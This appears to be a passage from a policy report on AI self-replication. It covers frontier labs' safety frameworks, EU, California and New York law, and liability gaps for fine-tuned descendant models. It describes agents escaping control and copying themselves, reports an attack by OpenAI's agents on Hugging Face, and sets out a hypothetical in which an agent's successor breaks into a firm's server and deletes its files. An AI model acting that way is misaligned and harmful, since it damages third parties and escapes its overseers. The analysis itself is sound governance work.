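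Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, makes the research threshold more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or

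9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic's attention has thus moved from copies that escape to successors that it builds itself.

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite was that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, headlined its report on the rewrite "The end of voluntary pauses". In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

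The collective action argument explains why Anthropic wanted weaker commitments in general, but not why it removed replication in particular. The only specific reason in the change log is the one from 2024. That reason was sound within its limits, since a model that can copy itself on a prepared machine may do little harm. But less than eight months after Anthropic removed the last mention of replication from its thresholds, its own researchers warned that small self-replicating systems might be possible soon.

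OpenAI made a similar change. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, as Pan and colleagues note. The second version, from April 2025, moved replication from the "tracked" categories to the "research" categories, so the ability to replicate no longer holds up a release, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. OpenAI explained that research categories could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include being measurable. It continued to track AI self-improvement. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so its treatment of replication may change again.

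Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed this level and added levels for models whose reasoning and stealth might let them undermine human control. The company presented the new levels as a way to deal with deceptive alignment, where a system only appears to share its developers' aims.

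The three companies could reasonably reply that a threshold for their own models does nothing about open-weight models that anyone can download, and that a model has to get past their monitoring before it can escape. However, self-replication is one of the few dangerous abilities outsiders can test directly. Pan and colleagues complain that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published too little about their replication tests for others to repeat them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still assessed self-replication as a separate risk in February 2026.

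### What the law requires

Company policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The laws require developers to assess certain risks, and the two state laws also require them to publish how they do so. None of the laws prohibits an AI system from copying itself or requires a person to approve each copy.

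The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the subject. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to consider. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since August 2026.

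A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet these duties. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, including through self-replication or the autonomous creation of other AI systems. They must therefore consider replication even if their own policies no longer have a threshold for it. But they decide, within limits, how much risk is acceptable. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, which concern AI used for high-risk purposes such as hiring.

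California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The causes listed in the law include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Anthropic handles these requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so removing replication from that policy did not change its duties under the law.

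New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register with the state from November 2026, as WXXI News reported in October.

### When someone alters the model

All three laws rely on the amount of computing used in training, which is a poor guide to whether a model can copy itself. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 27 billion weights that learned from 36 trillion tokens would take

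6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is below both the European and the Californian threshold, yet a model of this size made the three successive copies described earlier. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but the designation is not automatic.

The rules also leave a gap for altered models. If an AI system improves a model on its owner's behalf, the owner is still the developer, however little work people did. But if an outsider alters a published model, the original developer is not usually responsible for the new version. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the outsider takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For the 27-billion-weight model, a third is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 1.6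 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one hundred-thousandth of that threshold. An agent could therefore substantially change how the model behaves without anyone taking on new duties.

California's law has a similar gap, because an outsider counts as a frontier developer only after using enough computing power to pass the threshold. Lowering these thresholds would cover more descendant models, but it would also burden the many people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

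### Damage on a stranger's server

Suppose a company publishes a 27-billion-parameter model. A freelance programmer downloads it, runs it as an agent on a rented cloud server, and tells it to earn money by fixing software. The agent fine-tunes a copy of the model and gives it a new scaffold. This successor looks for more processors, breaks into a small engineering firm's server, installs itself and deletes files to make room. The firm loses $300,000 worth of work.

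The firm cannot sue the successor, which has no legal personality and owns nothing. It has three possible defendants.

| Defendant | The firm's best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The company that published the model | It released a model that could break into computers and copy itself | Somebody else altered the model and put it to use |
| The programmer | He started the agent and failed to supervise it | He may be hard to find or unable to pay |
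| The cloud company | It ignored signs of an attack from its server | It may have had no warning and no duty to watch its customers' programs |

The programmer is the most promising defendant. In most legal systems, the firm would have to show that he was careless and that his carelessness caused a kind of harm he could have foreseen. The more often researchers and news reports describe agents breaking out of their tasks, the harder it becomes to call such harm unforeseeable. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred people who develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The firm would still have to prove the rest of its case. Criminal law would probably not help much, since the main American computer crime statute generally requires that a person act knowingly or intentionally.

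Europe's new product liability rules wouldn't help the engineering firm, because only individuals can claim, and not for data they use for work. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and don't require proof of carelessness, so a family that lost its photographs the same way might have a claim. But they exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the model's publisher could argue that the defect arose only when the agent altered the model. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

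The firm's case gets weaker with every generation. The successor might build another system that causes the damage a year later, from an account opened with stolen details. The firm would then have to trace the damage back through machines whose logs may be gone. If it has an 80 per cent chance of proving each link, its chance of proving three is about 51 per cent (0.8³), and of proving four about 41 per cent. The programmer may already have switched off the original agent, believing that this ended the matter.

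The chain of responsibility is most likely to break between the programmer and the successor. The publisher can no longer control the model, the cloud company sees only a paying customer, and the programmer may not know that the successor exists. Only the firm whose server the successor has taken over can certainly switch it off, and that firm might face claims for poor security if the successor attacks others from there.

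Lawmakers could make whoever starts an agent liable for everything its descendants do, without proof of carelessness, much as some legal systems treat the keepers of dangerous animals. This would give users a strong reason to restrict copying, though it might also deter useful and fairly safe work. Compulsory insurance would help when the person liable could not pay. Under the Beijing scientists' rule, a person would have to approve and assist with every copy, so if somebody recorded who it was, each generation would have an identifiable human behind it. Neither liability nor the approval rule would identify anyone behind a copy that started in secret.
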